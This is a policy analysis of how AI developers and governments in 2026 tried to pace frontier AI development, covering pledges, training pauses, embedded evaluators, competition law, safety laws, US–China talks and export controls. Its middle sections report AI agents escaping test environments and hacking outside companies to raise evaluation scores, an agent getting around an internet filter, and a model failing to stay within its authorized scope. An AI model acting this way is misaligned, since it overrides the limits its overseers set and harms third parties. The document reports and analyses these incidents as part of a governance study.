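By June, Anthropic had made another promise, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if the pledge is meant as a sacrifice, but the pledge may still have some value as reassurance, because a developer in a race driven by fear of missing out needs to know that its rival would reciprocate. However, requiring every rival to slow down gives the least willing developer a veto over the rest.

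### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later.

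Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The letter asks the government to act and commits no company to anything, so no company can break it. Any effect it has is probably on what the companies expect of one another. A developer that sees its rival's chief scientist ask for a way to slow down may think the rival a little more likely to use one. But as with the remarks at Davos, someone in a true prisoner's dilemma could sign just as sincerely.

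### Pauses after a security breach

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. OpenAI later wrote in its post *Path to Astra* that it had suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

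OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. This time the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. In late September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By 30 November, OpenAI was referring to the September pause in the past tense and saying it had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

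OpenAI could have broken off these pauses with few consequences, since it had promised nobody a fixed length and could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Rivals also had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word, because they could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it in its own research.

It is hard to tell how rivals responded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, so it kept launching products while OpenAI paused. But because releases reflect earlier training, they don't show whether Anthropic sped up, slowed down or ignored OpenAI's decision.

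The timing also does not establish that OpenAI's first pause led to Anthropic's, because both companies had just learned that their own agents could break into other organizations' computers. In the models' terms, this raised both companies' estimates of the hazard, and each might have paused even without competitors. A company also has to repair a test environment that its agents can escape from, whatever its rivals are doing. And a developer that carried on as before had nothing to announce, so the public record contains more pauses than refusals to pause.

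### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

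His plan has three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On the same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

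Musk's version would do much less to hold back a race, because companies that limited only what they released would still worry about how far the others had got in private. Such hidden progress is how a firm cheats in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a detection lag.

Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself. A leader could benefit from a joint slowdown, because it stays in front if everyone slows in proportion. That makes its support for the plan easier to believe, but gives the companies behind it less reason to agree.

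Amodei (2026) believes that a company can change its rivals' behaviour by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition for staff makes some safety measures strategic complements, because a company that refuses to copy them loses people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns that candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, and that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the frontier also encourages others to race. Amodei's evidence is his own recollections, and a slowdown may not attract recruits as these practices do, because it would give ambitious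 researchers less to do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman's promise is the clearest case of one company matching another's commitment, and both companies have since let evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organizations. The table includes details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and from two of the evaluators, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

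| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | assess risks | employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture | examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | look for models that try to subvert their developer's controls | six people for four months, with limited access |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | analyse models during training | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings published |
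| OpenAI | METR | assess alignment and monitoring | focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | review OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks on site |

There is a good case for putting evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to hand over for testing. But OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less than Altman promised. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of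 the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's own, stronger pledge. If he is right, OpenAI matched its rival's promise within a day and carried out part of it within about two months. Falling short has brought criticism, but no other penalty large enough to matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

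Amodei had promised that evaluators could report key findings "without editorial control", but as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. It has also agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

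Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Its first choice of evaluator, Accenture, is large enough not to depend on it, but the two companies have a joint business group, which gives Accenture a reason to soften its criticism. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

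Outside evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three members of staff in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would have less information, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

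The job of OpenAI's four evaluators is to look for misbehaving models and weak safeguards, not to check how fast the company is moving, so a rival may learn little from them about whether OpenAI has resumed a paused training run. METR came closer to measuring speed at Anthropic. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. An agreement to limit the pace of progress would need measurements of this kind, but without such an agreement, rivals can use them to judge how fast they must move to keep up.

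### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not reacting to any particular incident, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That makes the delay a somewhat better test of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

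Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading companies are so close together. That looks modest next to METR's estimate. If Anthropic worked at twice the previous year's speed but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 77 per cent more progress than in the previous year.

The delay was also hard to observe. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders had never seen the original date and will not see the day training starts. The best independent support is the document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling its shares, which said the company had recently chosen to put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the schedule probably did change. But the filing doesn't bind Anthropic to any future delay, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

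Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, but this doesn't show how much the delay hurt the company, because a large index provider was adding the shares to its indexes, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei had earlier claimed that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. If so, its rivals used the time to catch up. That would happen in an ordinary race, but also in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader waits for the laggard before both slow down. The companies would slow down after the rivals caught up only in the pacing equilibrium, and METR's figures give no sign that Anthropic, at least, did.

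Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. However quickly AI learns to do research, a fixed wait limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year, to about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Anthropic's rule would have almost no effect at today's pace, while the longer wait could slow the fastest self-improvement. Both rules are weakened because the company can keep using the model for safety research and has to decide for itself which research counts.

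OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. It called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but announced no matching delay. The essay was probably not a response to Amodei's, since it appeared on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary and Pachocki had presented one of its main ideas on 22 November. OpenAI did pledge to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Publishing perplexity will not resolve that uncertainty. Pachocki has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

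### What competition law allows

A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but agreeing with competitors to do the same may be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and judge most others by their effects under the "rule of reason". An agreement to train models more slowly might escape automatic condemnation, but it would still delay better products for customers.

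A safety motive is a weaker antitrust defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and left such judgements to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

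EU law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI agreement would differ by holding back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it. EU law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the companies have to prove that theirs qualifies.

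The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four schemes for stopping work when a model proves dangerous. If each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge, but nothing obliges a developer to pause. If developers agree to pause under certain conditions, or if they all hire one auditor and agree to stop when any model fails its tests, each has more reason to trust that the others will stop, but the arrangement is easier to challenge in court. If the law requires the pause, the developers need no agreement. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a shared auditor is now plausible, although neither company has agreed to stop because of what METR finds at the other.

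Even a conditional promise carries some antitrust risk. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to fix prices as unlawful even when nobody accepted them, and a public offer to slow down if rivals do is similar in form. Jointly asking the government for rules is much safer. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, and that protection covers *Pacing the Frontier*.

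Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The United States already treats some cooperation more leniently. Gan cites guidance on joint research and standards, and a law on cooperative research also reduces the damages that registered joint ventures can face. But Congress wrote that law for companies that want to do research together, and it probably would not protect an agreement to do less research.

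The two proposals of 30 November differ on this point. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, explains that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. OpenAI's essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. If the standards limited the speed of research, the companies would probably need legal clearance before adopting them. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. A legal waiting period would also protect companies from accusations of conspiring to delay their products, because each would be obeying the government.

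## The record of governments: laws, accords and talks

Amodei wants a waiting period written into law because a law would also bind companies that would rather not slow down. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed AI safety laws, but none limits how fast a developer may go. These laws change payoffs by fining careless developers, and they change what information is available by requiring reports and audits. California's law also strengthens commitment by making a company's own published safety plan enforceable. The US government has resisted most binding rules, opened talks with China about AI risks and tightened controls on the chips that China can buy.

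### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

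So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems, and the companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, although a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

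The companies must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot speed up the detection of incidents that the company itself has missed.

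The incidents also happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). If internal work is exempt, the fines do not apply to a company that keeps a dangerous model off the market and uses it to build the next one, which is the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

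### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own plan, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once it is in the plan. But the company can rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. A law like this would require a company to disclose such a change but would not prevent it.

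Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. The state keeps these reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized yearly summary, so officials learn much more than rivals do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028. In October 2026, California also adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

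The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making such rules. In December 2025 it issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

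The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single standard would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes. Depending on what it requires, a national standard could also reduce racing, because it would bind every American developer equally. But a weak national rule that cancels stronger state rules would weaken safety requirements for everyone.

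Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the two, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Republican who introduced the bill with her had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

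### How the penalties compare with a lead

A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, so the largest EU fine would be about $600 million. But the Act bases the fine on the previous financial year, and OpenAI has grown quickly. By late September 2026 its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. The table shows how long OpenAI would need to bring in the amount of each fine at that rate.

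| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Time to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | about $600 million | 3 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million, after a first violation | 23 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |

A small lead can be worth more than any of these fines. Suppose OpenAI could release a model a month early by skipping safety work, and being first raised its sales by a tenth for that month. It would gain about $580 million, almost enough to pay the EU's maximum fine. A second such month would bring the total well above the fine, before subtracting the costs of serving the extra customers. The company also might not be fined.

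The prize for winning the race outright would be larger still. In the short race that Han and colleagues modelled, with an even chance of disaster, a penalty had to reach 17 per cent of the prize before joint safety became an equilibrium. A $600 million fine meets that condition only if the prize is worth less than about $3.5 billion, or 18 days of OpenAI's revenue. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma over a larger prize, the EU's fines alone will not make joint safety an equilibrium.

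Fines this small could still matter in the coexistence region, where a developer may need only slightly more reason to trust its rivals. Investigations also take up executives' time and can frighten customers. The Commission's power to keep a model out of the EU is a stronger threat than its fines. Any company that makes over 3 per cent of its sales there would lose more in sales from a year's exclusion than it would pay in the largest fine. But exclusion reduces only what a company earns from its products, so a developer that wanted above all to build a far more capable system could accept the loss and continue its research elsewhere. A Chinese developer with no European customers would lose nothing.

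### The White House Accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to review the most advanced models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August the government was not making the rules public, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Companies cannot coordinate on a standard that some of them cannot read, though secrecy may protect sensitive details about what models can do.

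On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public one-page document. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check these controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The Accord is not legally enforceable, and the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

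At first the Accord had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and agree on minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by that date. The deadlines strengthen the commitment slightly, because they make a broken promise easier to notice.

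The Accord does little to help a company learn whether its rivals are holding back. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording under which auditors report to each company's own board. None of the four promises concerns speed, so a company could keep all of them and still race.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). These meetings could eventually produce the shared threshold that an agreement to slow down needs. But such an agreement carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, as Crowell & Moring note. The Accord doesn't protect the companies from these suits, since a White House endorsement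 doesn't change antitrust law.

Existing law could indirectly give the Accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. A company that advertised an independent audit but never had one might face a similar charge. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against competitors. He seems more likely to punish deception than to support a joint slowdown.

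### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

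Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue with China on AI should prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, said that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

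The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but neither side has defined a "major" action, so neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

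None of this restricts how quickly either country develops AI. The talks also don't change the payoffs, so like any reassurance, they help mainly if each government races because it expects the other to. A shared method of testing models might bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, and the less worried side's estimate matters most. The channel could also keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

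A channel between governments works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Each government also decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. A government that suspected its own developers had made a dangerous breakthrough would have reasons to keep quiet, and the other side could not use the channel to check.

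### Promises to stay ahead

In a speech at the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he added "we have to be careful" with it. He has also described his country as the proud world leader in the technology. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the speech or Bessent's account of the summit better reflected American policy.

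Supporters of this position think that regulation would weaken American developers while Chinese developers continued, and that whoever leads will decide how the technology is used. If China will race regardless, a promise to stay ahead does little to reduce cooperation. But if China is unsure whether to race, such promises, like other talk of a race, can make American restraint seem less likely and winning seem more important. They also make restraint more embarrassing for the leader who made them.

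### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the main American measure that directly affects how fast China can develop AI, but the policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. They add that Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

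The best argument for the controls is that they can give the leading country time to be cautious. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front. Amodei made this argument at Davos when he said that, without chip sales to China, he would need to reach an understanding only with Hassabis. Scarce chips would also slow any country that tried to race ahead in breach of a future agreement. A country that controls the supply can also ask for information in return for chips. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which would be a start towards counting them.

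The first of these benefits depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, and no American law or policy requires that. If American developers respond to a larger lead by continuing at full speed, the controls will not have made AI development safer. They may have made it less safe abroad, because a developer left far behind can win only by cutting corners. A wide enough lead also removes the leader's reason to bargain, as in Stafford and Trager's model. China can also respond by making its own chips, which would be harder for Americans to count than Nvidia's.

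Export controls would encourage restraint more directly if they depended on how developers behave, for example if the United States allowed more sales to Chinese developers that accepted inspections. So far the controls have followed trade and diplomacy instead, which gives Chinese developers no reason to be more careful. Trump put off tougher limits before his trip and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He has suggested that sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might be possible in two or three years, when better chips exist. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule.

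Members of Congress from both parties want to make the chip controls stricter and more permanent. Lau and colleagues report that one proposal for the annual defence bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban would be a more credible commitment than a policy that changes every few months, so it would slow China's progress more dependably. But the president could no longer offer to lift the ban in exchange for China's restraint without Congress's agreement.

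### What three arms treaties suggest

A common claim about arms control is that restraint lasts when the parties face equal limits and can verify each other's compliance. The results of three treaties partly support this.

| Treaty | Limits | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | unequal | no inspections, but battleships are hard to hide | battleship limits largely held until the end of 1936 |
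| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | equal: no weapons for anyone | none | the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | equal: no missiles of the banned types | inspections until 2001 | both sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 |

The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew it would accept this ratio. The treaty stopped an expensive race in battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. But the navies shifted much of their competition to cruisers, which had no limit on total numbers until 1930. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required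 two years' notice that it would leave. Equal limits might have removed that grievance, but Britain and the United States had more than one ocean to defend, so they would have seen equal fleets as a Japanese advantage.

The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the naval treaty, set equal terms for its members. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not return to them, even though it suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. Restraint was therefore its best choice whatever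 the Soviet Union did, so it hardly needed a treaty to hold back.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two thirds of them Soviet, and each had stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. They argued for five years without resolving the dispute, and the treaty collapsed. The United States had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of this kind, so the collapse had at least two possible causes. The United States detected the suspected breach without inspectors but could not get Russia to reverse it.

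Secrecy explains the three results better than equality does. Restraint lasted longest where the parties could see what they had limited, with or without inspectors, and failed fastest where they couldn't. Three famous cases can't prove this, though, especially since governments accept inspections most readily when they already want a treaty to last.

### How AI differs from warships and missiles

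Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Research into better training methods is easier to hide, like work in a biological laboratory. A treaty that limited only data centres might therefore push the competition into research, much as limits on battleships in the 1920s pushed naval competition into other types of warship.

AI also changes faster than warships or missiles. Two years' notice gave Japan's rivals time to design new ships before the treaty expired. But AI developers release several generations of models in two years, and a company can copy a finished model in hours. A limit on computing power permits more dangerous systems every year as methods improve, whereas a limit on missile numbers stays meaningful for decades. An AI agreement would need a way to revise its limits without negotiating a new treaty each time.

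The two superpowers earned nothing from the missiles they scrapped, but AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars from the same models that worry governments. Private companies also do most AI development, so a government would have to control its own developers before it could promise another state anything about them. No current American law lets the government limit how fast companies develop AI.

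Unlike a hidden missile, a hidden AI system might threaten the state that hides it, which gives that state a reason for restraint. The Soviet Union took a similar risk at Sverdlovsk and continued anyway, which suggests that such a danger deters cheating only if it is very large and the cheating state believes it is.

The table sets the main measures against what each of them changes.

| Measure | Payoffs | Information | Commitment |
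|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | fines too small to offset a valuable lead; exclusion from the market costs more | incident reports and model evaluations for the Commission | one company or member state cannot withdraw the rules alone |
| California and New York laws | very small fines | incident reports, mostly for officials | in California, safety plans bind until the company changes them |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | little direct change | independent checks every year | published safety work becomes harder to neglect |
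| White House Accord | no penalty of its own | audits for each company's board | public promises with dates, but no enforcement |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | no change | warnings of incidents, and perhaps testing methods | no limits to keep |
| US chip export controls | slower progress for China whatever its conduct; a larger American lead | some data on where chips are | weak while the rules keep changing |
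| Leaders' promises to stay ahead | may increase the value placed on winning | lower each side's expectation that the other will hold back | make later restraint harder to defend at home |
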